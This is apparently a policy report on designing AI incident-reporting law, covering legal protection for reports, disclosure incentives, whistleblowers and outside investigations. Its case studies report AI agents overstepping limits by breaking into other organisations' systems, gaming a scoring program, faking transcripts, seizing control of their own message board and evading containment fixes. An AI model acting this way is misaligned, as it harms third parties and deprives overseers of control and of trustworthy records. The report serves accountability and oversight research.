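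Requiring the makers of open models to report flaws they find in their own tests would still be useful. Deployers, the companies that build models into products and services, are better placed to report harm after release because they know what task an agent had and what it was allowed to access. However, Matias and Zhang point out that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. A duty on every deployer would bring back CIRCIA's scale and costs, so legislators should start with agents that can do serious damage, such as those that move money or control equipment.

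Victims and users can report incidents even when they have no duty to. Hugging Face disclosed its breach five days before OpenAI came forward, as Arnold and Llerena recount. New York will let members of the public report critical safety incidents, as California already does. But according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the form must ask everyone why the event qualifies. A website owner who has noticed strange traffic can't answer that. In Europe, developers that sign the code of practice must give users, downstream companies and others a clear way to report incidents, as the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) explains. But those reports go to the developer, so they are not much of a check on it.

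A second group that reports incidents, such as victims, would help an authority estimate how many it is missing. Suppose developers report 20 incidents in a year and victims report 10, with five on both lists. Developers reported half of the incidents that victims did. If they also reported half of all incidents, the true total is about 40, and 15 are on neither list. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. In practice, serious incidents will tend to appear on both, so the true total would probably be higher than 40.

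More reporters do not always mean more independent evidence, though. If 10,000 companies use the same faulty agent, their reports may all describe one fault. Matias and Zhang also warn that the lack of standards for AI incidents will make reports unreliable, and that an authority needs to keep the burden of reporting low and manage conflicts of interest. Agreeing on a common form before inviting many more people to report would make sense.

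Victims of cyberattacks may be able to supply some of the additional reports. Once CIRCIA takes effect, CISA could ask every organization that reports a cyberattack whether an AI agent seemed to be involved. Many won't know. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* notes that attacks by agents are hard to trace and will likely become harder to trace as open-weight models improve. But a victim's report would at least record when the intrusion happened and what traces it left, which officials could compare with the logs of a dozen developers.

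## What legal protection should a reporter get when it is also the source of the hazard?

Comparing a victim's report with a developer's logs works only if the developer is candid about what the logs contain. CIRCIA encourages candor by limiting what authorities and litigants may do with a report. The same protection is harder to justify for a frontier developer, because its own system may have caused the harm.

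### CIRCIA's protections

The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* contains the main protections:

- No federal, state, local or tribal government may regulate or penalize an organization using information that came solely from its report to CISA. The exception is a regulator that expressly lets organizations meet its own reporting rules by filing with CISA.
- Reports are exempt from public records requests under federal, state and local law.
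- An organization does not give up legal privilege, such as the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice, or trade secret protection by reporting.
- Nobody can sue an organization merely for submitting a required report. Litigants also cannot obtain the report or use it as evidence, and the same applies to any document the organization created solely to prepare it.

CIRCIA protects the report an organization files about a breach, but the organization remains answerable for its conduct. A regulator that learns of the breach from a customer or a newspaper can still investigate. Litigants can still demand logs, emails and anything else the organization did not create just for the report. Patients whose records leaked can still sue a hospital for poor security, because CIRCIA bars only lawsuits over the act of reporting.

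Federal agencies may use reports for listed purposes, such as finding security flaws, countering specific threats of death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting crimes that arise from the incident. The reports may also inform new cybersecurity regulations. Voluntary reports get the same protections. The bar on lawsuits over mandatory reports covers only reports that comply with CISA's final rule, so companies cannot rely on it until CISA issues that rule.

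### When the reporter is not a victim

CIRCIA protects victims partly out of fairness and partly because the government needs their help. The fairness argument is much weaker when a developer's agent breaks into someone else's network. The developer trained the model, decided what the agent could reach and which safeguards to switch off, and hopes to profit from the result. Its interests may also differ from the government's, because it may have to stop a test or delay a product if it reports an escaped agent.

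Copying CIRCIA's rules would also leave the injured party worse off. If Hugging Face had sued OpenAI over the July breach, a rule like CIRCIA's would have stopped Hugging Face from using OpenAI's incident report as evidence, even though OpenAI knew far more about what the agents had been doing.

CIRCIA's permission to investigate related crimes would work differently too. After an ordinary hack, investigators use the victim's report to pursue the hacker. If the developer's own agent did the hacking, investigators might look at the developer first, and its lawyers would see that risk before filing a report.

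The argument about cooperation, however, gets stronger, because most of the evidence of a control incident is in the developer's logs, whereas the police, internet providers and security companies may all hold some evidence of an ordinary hack. If the developer says nothing about a control incident, there may be no investigation at all.

Companies that report cyber incidents can be partly to blame for them too, and this has never ruled out protection. Under CIRCIA, a hospital that ignored security warnings for a year gets the same protection as one with excellent defenses. SolarWinds was both a victim and the intruders' route into its customers' networks. Software vendors routinely announce flaws in products they wrote and sold. With AI, a greater difficulty than blame is that the company responsible may also be the only witness.

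### When does it pay to report?

A simple model shows when a developer that cares only about money would report. It should do so when

R < p × D

where R is the cost of reporting, p is the chance that outsiders discover the event if the developer keeps quiet, and D is the cost to the developer if they do. R includes lawyers, staff time, and the lawsuits and scrutiny that a report attracts. D includes similar costs, plus any penalty for failing to report and the damage from having hidden the event.

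The table applies the model to two events that the developer must report by law or face a $1 million penalty. In one, an agent breaks into another company. In the other, an agent falsifies records inside the developer's network, and only the developer's logs show it. The figures are illustrative.

| | Break-in at another company | Event seen only in internal logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reporting (R) | $8 million | $2 million |
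| Chance of discovery (p) | 60% | 2% |
| Cost if discovered (D), including the $1 million penalty | $21 million | $21 million |
| Expected cost of silence (p × D) | $12.6 million | $420,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Report | Stay silent |

The penalty changes neither decision. It adds $600,000 to the expected cost of hiding the break-in, which the developer would have reported anyway, but only $20,000 to the expected cost of hiding the internal event.

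Much larger fines might not be enough either. New York's original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeats, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). With a $30 million fine, hiding the internal event would cost an expected $1 million, half the cost of reporting it. Reporting would be cheaper only if the fine exceeded $80 million. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, exceeds that amount for companies with revenue above about $2.7 billion. The American states would often impose no fine, because few events of this kind are critical safety incidents.

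Legislators can also lower the cost of reporting through legal protection, or raise the chance of discovery through audits and whistleblowers. In this example, the developer would report the internal event if reporting cost less than $420,000, or if the chance of discovery rose above about 10%. Combining the two would require a smaller change in each. If legal protection halved the cost of reporting to $1 million, a 5% chance of discovery would be enough.

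Arnold and Llerena point out that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. In the model, this makes reporting more burdensome for the most candid developers. A legal duty to report corrects this imbalance only if companies that stay silent face a real risk of being caught.

The model leaves out conscience and the value of a reputation for honesty. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed events that a company weighing only the factors in the model might have hidden. The model describes the financial pressure on a developer, which may grow with competition, but it does not predict what any particular company will do.

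#### Choosing not to look

A developer has to find an event before it can decide whether to report it. Suppose searching the logs costs $500,000 and would certainly uncover the internal event, and legal protection has cut the cost of reporting to $300,000. Searching and reporting would then cost $800,000 in total.

If the developer doesn't search, outsiders still have a 2% chance of discovering the event. But their discovery would cost the developer less, say $10 million, because it hid nothing and missed no deadline that starts when it discovers an event itself. The expected cost of not searching is therefore $200,000. The search alone would cost more than that, even if reporting were free.

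A developer can still save money by searching for flaws, because it can fix those it finds. If a fix removes a 1% chance of an event that would cost the developer $100 million, the search is worth $1 million to it. Harm to others, such as a hospital or a police department, adds to that value only if a court or regulator could make the developer pay for it, or if publicity would hurt the developer's business. Broad immunity would therefore give developers less reason to search.

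Protecting reports is therefore no substitute for mandatory log searches, though the law could instead protect only developers that search.

### How aviation treats people who caused the problem

NASA's confidential reporting system is a better precedent here than CIRCIA because pilots often use it to report their own mistakes, such as straying from an assigned altitude. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, sets out the system's rules in its guidance *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

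Each report form has a strip that identifies the reporter. NASA can use the strip to ask follow-up questions, then date-stamps it and returns it as a receipt without keeping a copy. NASA does not give the FAA anything that could reveal who was involved, and the ban on using reports in enforcement also covers information derived from them. The FAA says there has been no breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. According to NASA, the program's professional staff consists of mechanics, retired controllers, and active and retired pilots, so people with aviation experience read the reports.

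The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA refers reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, without removing the names from either.

The FAA can still learn about a mistake from another source and find that the reporter broke the rules. However, it will not impose a civil penalty or suspend the person's certificate if they meet four conditions:

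- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competence.
- No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person proves that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The phrase "should have known" would be especially useful in an AI law because a developer could not keep its protection by failing to look for problems. Other conditions would need to change. "Inadvertent" would have to refer to decisions by the developer's staff, because an agent's escape may surprise everyone at the company even though someone deliberately switched off the monitoring that would have caught it. Requiring a five-year clean record may also be too strict for a company that runs millions of tests. Denying protection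 when a developer repeats a failure it had promised to fix would make more sense.

Aviation's protections work partly because reporters are individuals who fear losing their certificates, and because there are so many pilots that removing a name usually hides who filed the report. Neither is true of a dozen AI companies. The FAA's treatment of organizations is a closer comparison. Under the policy described in *AC 120-66C* (2020), the agency forgoes enforcement when an organization finds its own violations, discloses them and promptly takes steps to stop them from happening again.

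### Three designs

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer dismisses an alert about an agent. A week later, the agent breaks into a hospital's scheduling system during a test, and the developer discovers the break-in a month after it happens. What happens next depends on how the law protects reports.

#### Broad immunity

Under broad immunity, nobody can fine or sue the developer over the break-in once it reports. This would probably produce the most candid reports. But the hospital would have to pay for its own losses, and the developer would have less reason to improve how its staff handle alerts. In the 1970s, the FAA came to believe that the immunity in aviation's reporting program kept it from enforcing its rules properly. Its attempt to cut the immunity back met strong opposition. Legislators should expect similar resistance if they start with too much protection and try to remove some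 later.

IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbors from liability arising from taking part in a reporting system. That could mean liability for filing the report or for the event it discloses. Any statute based on the proposal would have to specify which liability it covers.

#### Protecting the report

CIRCIA protects the report but not the underlying conduct. If the same rule applied to AI developers, a hospital could sue a developer over a break-in and demand its logs, but it could not use the developer's incident report in court. A regulator that heard about the break-in from the hospital could still investigate.

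Protecting a report but not the conduct it describes works well when somebody outside the company knows about the event. If the event appears only in internal logs, the report may be the regulator's only source of information, so protecting it could in practice protect the conduct as well.

The law also has to settle whether a regulator may use a report to find other evidence. The FAA's rule expressly protects information derived from a report. CIRCIA is less clear about whether a regulator that reads a report can then demand the logs and base a case on them. An AI law should allow this, because otherwise a developer could make evidence unusable by mentioning it in a report. Allowing it does make reporting riskier for the developer.

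#### A conditional safe harbor

A conditional safe harbor reduces that risk by offering lower penalties, or none, in exchange for good conduct. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage candid, early reports. The aviation rules suggest suitable conditions. To qualify, the developer would have to:

- report on time and notify the hospital
- answer questions truthfully and preserve its logs
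- search for similar events
- fix the cause by an agreed date
- show that nobody on its staff deliberately caused or concealed the break-in.

The developer could still qualify for protection if the engineer had dismissed the alert by mistake, but not if a manager had ordered staff to ignore alerts so the test would finish on time. In either case, the hospital could sue for its losses.

The drawback is that the developer cannot know on the first day whether it will meet every condition, so a cautious lawyer may advise it to say as little as possible. Legislators can deal with this by combining the second and third designs, so that a use restriction automatically protects every honest report and relief from penalties depends on what the developer does afterward.

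A safe harbor also gives developers little reason to report if the penalty it removes is small. Under California's law, a report might reveal that a large developer had broken its own published safety framework, which carries a fine of up to $1 million. Waiving that fine would make little difference to a leading lab. Larger penalties for hiding an incident or failing to fix its cause would make the safe harbor more attractive, as long as developers that come forward can avoid them. For voluntary schemes, IAPS suggests something like a bond, in which developers pay a sum up front and gradually get it back if they participate in good faith.

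In November, the White House task force reportedly proposed a 12-month limit on liability, which could serve as a pilot if officials attached conditions like these. Officials should record how many reports arrive, how complete they are and whether developers fix the causes. If the number of reports rose but they contained nothing useful, the government would have given up penalties with little benefit.

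### Would protection hide negligence?

The main objection is that these rules would keep evidence of negligence from its victims. A report may contain the clearest account of who ignored a warning. If the public cannot request it and a court cannot admit it, the hospital may struggle to prove what the developer already knows. A developer could even use the reporting process to shield its investigators' findings by telling them to write everything "for the report."

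CIRCIA limits this tactic by protecting only documents that an organization creates solely to prepare its report. That limit would be weaker in an AI law that required more detailed reports, such as a full analysis of causes, because a developer might create its most revealing document solely to comply, and the protection could then cover it.

One reply is that without protection the developer might never write a candid account, because it could have lawyers run the investigation so that privilege covered as much as possible. The hospital would then be no better off, and the authority would learn less. Even with protection, the logs, messages and test plans would remain available to the court, and they are usually better evidence than a summary written weeks later.

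This reply works only if the hospital knows it has something to sue over and the logs still exist. None of the three state AI acts requires developers to notify affected parties or to preserve logs after an incident. GovAI recommends specifying what data developers must keep. Legislators should impose both duties before they restrict the use of reports.

The law could also protect less of each report. The date, the systems the agent entered and the information it took should be available to the affected party and usable in court. Protection could then cover the developer's assessment of its own mistakes, the part its lawyers would most want to remove. An independent investigation could give the public a separate account of serious cases. Developers that lie in a report should lose protection for all of it.

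Even with these limits, some victims will have weaker cases than if they could use the whole report. That seems acceptable when the report reveals events that nobody outside the company would otherwise discover. It is much harder to justify for break-ins that the victim has already found, because the developer then has good reason to report anyway.

### What the AI laws offer now

California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports from public records laws. In the New York State Senate text, the exemption still applies when the state's AI office sends a report to another government body. Illinois also exempts unredacted safety audits and the auditors' working papers.

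None of the three acts has a clause that restricts how reports may be used or preserves privilege, and enforcers are likely to see the reports. The Illinois attorney general receives every one, and New York's office must consider passing reports to the state's attorney general. California's reports go to an emergency agency that has no power to sue under the act. Its role looks a little like NASA's in aviation, but it may share the reports with other state agencies.

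The acts do not guarantee lower penalties for developers that report promptly, though fines depend on the severity of the violation, so an attorney general could be more lenient with a cooperative developer. The acts also excuse false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk if the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. That should give some comfort to a developer whose early report turns out to be wrong.

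Victims keep whatever rights they have under other laws. The New York and Illinois acts do not give them a new right to sue, and New York's act also allows a large developer to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

#### Whistleblowers

Internal events are more likely to come to light when employees speak up. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the most detailed state protections. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if those employees have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report their concerns to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, or colleagues with power to investigate.

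Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for disclosures, update the employee who made the disclosure every month on the investigation, and generally share disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. The court can award attorney's fees to an employee who wins.

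The Illinois protections are similar, and employees there can also take concerns to the emergency management agency that receives incident reports. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* adds that the act amended the state's general whistleblower law to prohibit retaliation for good-faith disclosures of violations. New York dropped the whistleblower protections that appeared in earlier drafts of its law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

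The whistleblower protections in the California and Illinois AI acts have the same gap as their reporting rules. Suppose an engineer finds that an agent has sent the police a false tip, and managers decide to keep quiet. The company probably hasn't broken either act, because the tip is not a critical safety incident and poses no danger on the scale of 50 deaths. The engineer would have to rely on general whistleblower law. Legislators could close the gap by protecting anyone who discloses a control incident that the developer has hidden from the authority or an affected party. That protection should extend to contractors and outside evaluators, who may have run the test themselves but are not the developer's employees.

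## Who can check a developer's account, and what should follow a report?

Employees can check what a company tells the government. After a cyberattack, several outside parties usually can too, because the attack leaves traces in many places. Cloud providers see the traffic, customers notice stolen data, and security firms recognize tools from other break-ins. Police sometimes seize an attacker's server and find a list of victims on it.

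Even attackers can contradict a victim's account. Ransomware gangs publish samples of stolen files to prove they broke in. In November 2023, one gang complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it had attacked, had not disclosed the breach. The gang wanted money, and the four-day disclosure rule it cited had not yet taken effect. Still, a company has less to gain from playing down an attack if it expects the attackers to publicize it.

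An AI incident that reaches another organization can also produce two accounts. In October 2026 Trajectory Labs, a small evaluation firm, gave AI agents an impossible task. The agents searched for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated Epoch staff. Both organizations published reports on the same day in November. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, argues that each behaved well because it was certain the other would publish. Two reports are weak evidence for that, as Neely concedes, but an organization that expects the other to publish does have an incentive to behave well.

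If an agent never leaves the developer's network, there is usually only one set of records, and the agent may have altered it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in the Hugging Face case had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. By July 19, agents had also gained administrator-level control of a system that ran their message board, which OpenAI copied on July 20. The investigators thought tampering with the messages was unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

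The developer also controls the model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model behind most of the agents, so the investigators could not run it to test whether it would repeat its behavior. They also depended on OpenAI's staff to explain the data. Until their third visit, they thought a term that appeared throughout the messages referred to a project phase, but it was an agent's name.

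### Keeping the evidence

GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. The Hugging Face case suggests that this data should include the time of each action an agent takes. OpenAI's transcripts showed roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took each action. The company said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. A regulator would need more precise records to determine whether staff received an alert before or after an agent escaped.

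Developers should keep a time-stamped log of each agent's actions, along with its instructions and permissions, monitoring alerts, and a note of what staff decided to do about each alert. They should store copies where agents can't change them. After a serious incident, they should also keep the model in a form that investigators can run under secure conditions.

How long they keep all this matters too. OpenAI's agents had accessed the New South Wales government's bushfire data at least 91 days before the company found out, so a 90-day retention rule would have allowed OpenAI to delete the evidence before it knew to look. A year would be a safer minimum. Storage is cheap compared with review. Keeping the 50 petabytes that OpenAI searched would cost about $1 million a month at two cents per gigabyte per month, a common list price for cloud storage. The company was spending that much on its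 review every two days.

### Whose agent was it?

Victims can check a developer's account only if they know which developer to ask. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes the UK AI Security Institute's July test, in which an agent created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project into accepting malicious code. To the maintainer, the identities would have looked like ordinary contributors.

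GovAI recommends more reliable agent attribution, which means tracing an agent's actions to whoever is running it. One method is for agents to identify themselves when they visit a website, as search engines' crawlers do. This might have let the State Department trace the first visa application to Anthropic in May. It would not help with an agent that hides its identity or works through a computer it has broken into.

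For those cases, developers need to log their agents' outgoing connections and should be required to search those logs when the authority sends a victim's evidence. OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to link the attack to its own agents, and a formal request to every developer might have saved most of that time. The attack on Hugging Face had ended by then, but METR notes that agents kept compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13, so an earlier match could still have limited the damage.

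### What an outside investigation added

OpenAI let outsiders check part of its account of the breach. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company over three visits. Their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's own is 37, according to Fortune (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

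The investigators also revised the explanation of why the agents broke in. OpenAI's first post said it was to get the test's answers. METR's report concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, because many had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for a way to fool the program. Removing the impossible tasks might therefore have removed the agents' reason to attack, but hiding the answers more carefully would not have.

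They could easily have missed some of this. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they questioned whether the set was complete, OpenAI provided a fuller set of 1,196, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt wrote that their understanding "shifted greatly" as a result. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but an investigator with legal powers could have demanded the fuller set at the start.

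The agreement imposed other limits. OpenAI set the dates and could redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the work. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It also discloses that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

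Jackson and Ford (2026) object in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the company under investigation chose its investigators and decided what they saw. They also point out that the three investigators could not read all the material, so they relied heavily on AI to analyze it, including one of the models involved in the incident.

Arnold and Llerena sort the open questions about the breach into how worrying the agents' behavior was, how good OpenAI's safety practices were, and whether the danger had passed. The outside investigation mostly addressed the first, examining the agents' instructions, reasoning and attempts at concealment. The agreement left out whether OpenAI's staff should have responded sooner and whether its fixes will work, so the public still has only OpenAI's word on both.

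Tracing the behavior to its cause would take more access. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for earlier examples. In this case, the training data might have shown whether OpenAI had been rewarding the behavior for months. METR accepts that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner.

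GovAI proposes mandatory independent investigations after sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. In 2024, CSET proposed a dedicated investigation agency. A government should choose the investigators and define their scope, even if it doesn't employ all of them. It would also need a budget for computing. METR's computing credits alone were worth a fifth of the $2 million a year that California's justice department expected to spend on SB 53.

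### Did the fix work?

A good investigation is of little use if the developer changes nothing. GovAI recommends that developers submit a plan to fix each failure, that officials follow up, and that other developers learn what went wrong.

OpenAI tightened its controls in early July, but they failed within about a day of testing being resumed. If OpenAI had needed to show an outsider that the new controls worked, someone might have tried to get around them first. The Trajectory Labs agents also got around a fix. When the firm redirected them to a local copy of Epoch's website, they detected that it was a copy and returned to the live site twice.

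NIST's October guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), recommends testing controls with both people and AI systems before relying on them. A law could go further and require developers to state the cause of an incident, the change they made and the test that shows the change works. It could also let the authority delay a restart after the most serious incidents.

The plan must also address the right cause. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, argues that describing agents as "going rogue" obscures the conditions that OpenAI created. A developer that bases its plan on that description might retrain the model and leave the network connections, broken tasks and unread alerts as they were.

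### Assessors inside the labs

An assessor already working inside the company might notice an incident early, while an investigator who arrives afterward has to reconstruct it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluation services, but the dates support this argument.

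In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with narrower pilots, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Not tied to a single project | Six staff; Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
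| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception | Six weeks on site |
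| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers; also publishes findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits in public essential to the deal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule on employee statements would be a serious handicap after an incident, because the reason somebody dismissed an alert may exist only in that person's memory.

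In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge but welcomes the choice of assessors, since nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. He adds that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for the company.

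Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't remove them. The same is true of the federal inspectors stationed at every US nuclear power plant. AI assessors work inside a company by agreement with it, and OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce last only weeks or months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of internal tests, so its staff may never observe an incident.

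Governments could make these arrangements more useful by letting assessors notify the authority without the developer's approval when they find an event the developer should have reported. Some developers might respond by giving assessors less access, so the law would eventually have to require a minimum.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried an investigation body for cyber incidents. In May 2021, President Biden signed an executive order directing the Department of Homeland Security to set up the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board's members, who were federal officials and private-sector experts, reviewed major incidents and recommended improvements. The board could not punish companies or order them to change anything.

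The board's best-known report, published in April 2024, covered a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China read senior US officials' email through Microsoft's cloud service. The State Department had discovered the break-in with the help of detailed logs that Microsoft charged extra for. The board found that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

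The board also got Microsoft to correct its own account of the hack. In September 2023 the company had published a likely explanation of how the hackers obtained a key that let them into the accounts. It later told the board that it had not found the evidence for this, but it left the explanation online until March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly about a correction. A report form would not have achieved this, because it took people who understood the subject and kept asking.

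The board had no subpoena power, and Congress did not grant the department's request to give it that power. Microsoft cooperated anyway, perhaps partly because the victims included some of its largest customers, but an AI developer with fewer government contracts might not cooperate.

On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump took office, the department's acting secretary dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against US telephone companies, and it never published its findings. It still had no members at the end of 2025, and it has played no visible part in the response to the AI incidents of 2026.

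An AI investigation body would therefore need a statute, its own budget and members with fixed terms. It would also need subpoena power, although the Microsoft report shows that a board can achieve a lot without it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes, has all of these. Conflicts of interest would be harder to avoid than in aviation because there are so few experts.

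### Three phases

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a reporting law that includes investigation and repair from the start. It bases the design on nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous biological agents, where a single accident could also threaten national security.

In the preparatory phase, before releasing a model, a developer writes a "national security case", which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model can't help a technically skilled user who is not a security expert to find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakens a claim in the case counts as an incident, even if nobody has been harmed.

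In the rapid response phase, the developer must notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident, and the agency can coordinate emergency containment. In the final phase, which Ortega calls "hardening defenses", the agency investigates the cause, with access to the model and relevant documents. It can then require every relevant developer to improve its safety and security.

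Ortega borrows two practices from the nuclear and other regimes, defining incidents clearly in advance and including events that come before harm. The 24-hour limit is less strict than the rules for US nuclear plants, which must report many events within one to eight hours. The last phase resembles aviation, where the NTSB investigates a crash and the FAA then writes new rules. Aviation separates these jobs so that investigators can criticize the regulator, whereas Ortega gives both to one agency. That agency might act faster, but it would find it awkward to report that its own rules had failed.

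As written, the proposal covers only models that the public can use, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, in which most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. Ortega notes that the same approach could cover internal use. Suppose OpenAI had claimed in such a case that its test agents could not reach the internet. When staff noticed in May that some had, they would have had a day to report it, and nobody would have needed to decide whether the agents were deceptive. The weak point is that developers write the claims, and a vague claim is hard to contradict, so the agency would have to review each case before relying on it.

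### What the authority has to do

All of these remedies depend on a competent reader, who first has to decide which reports need immediate action. A sensible order would put continuing danger first, then events that someone outside the developer needs to act on, then behavior nobody has seen before. The Medicare breach would have ranked near the top because the flaw in the portal was still open.

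The authority must also get information to people who can use it. Arnold and Llerena criticize state laws that limit how officials share what they learn about internal use, because the federal government will usually lead on threats to national security. They suggest sharing more information with allies, including the UK AI Security Institute, and publishing it where that is safe. Much of the best early analysis of the Hugging Face breach came from academics, online skeptics and employees of rival labs who discussed it in public.

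Developers also need feedback after incidents are reported. GovAI points out that the EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. When the authority warns other developers about a serious failure, it could give them a month to check whether they have the same problem and report back. In July 2026, developers had only OpenAI's public posts to prompt such a check.

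No existing office can do all of this.

| | California's Office of Emergency Services | CISA | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives AI incident reports by law | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can demand more information | No, under SB 53 | Yes, once CIRCIA takes effect, but only about cyber incidents | Yes |
| Can examine the model | No | No | Yes |
| Can press for a fix | No | No | Yes, with fines for refusing |
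| Main strength | Experience in coordinating emergencies | Reaches many possible victims | Legal powers |
| Main weakness | Depends on what developers choose to tell it | No duty to handle AI control incidents | Unclear coverage of research prototypes |

The AI Office appears to have the strongest formal authority, but its enforcement powers are only four months old. In a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and others describe California's approach as "trust but verify" and say the state must strengthen the evaluators and assessors it would rely on for verification. At the federal level, NIST has a center with technical expertise in advanced AI, but it writes voluntary guidance and does not regulate. A federal investigation body could combine the center's knowledge with CISA's contacts. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI supports stronger public institutions, though it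 would also have a strong interest in how they used their powers.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. That is a little harsh, since under the guidance developers should coordinate with affected parties and create channels for outsiders to report incidents. But its advice is mainly for developers. A hospital that finds a strange intruder in its systems needs to know which records to save, whom to ask, and what to do if the developer's answer seems incomplete.

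The authority could assign each affected party a caseworker, who would pass that party's questions to the developer and compare the answers with the preserved logs. Services Australia took 12 days to ask OpenAI for details of the Medicare breach. A caseworker who had handled an earlier break-in could have helped the agency send a list of questions on the first day.
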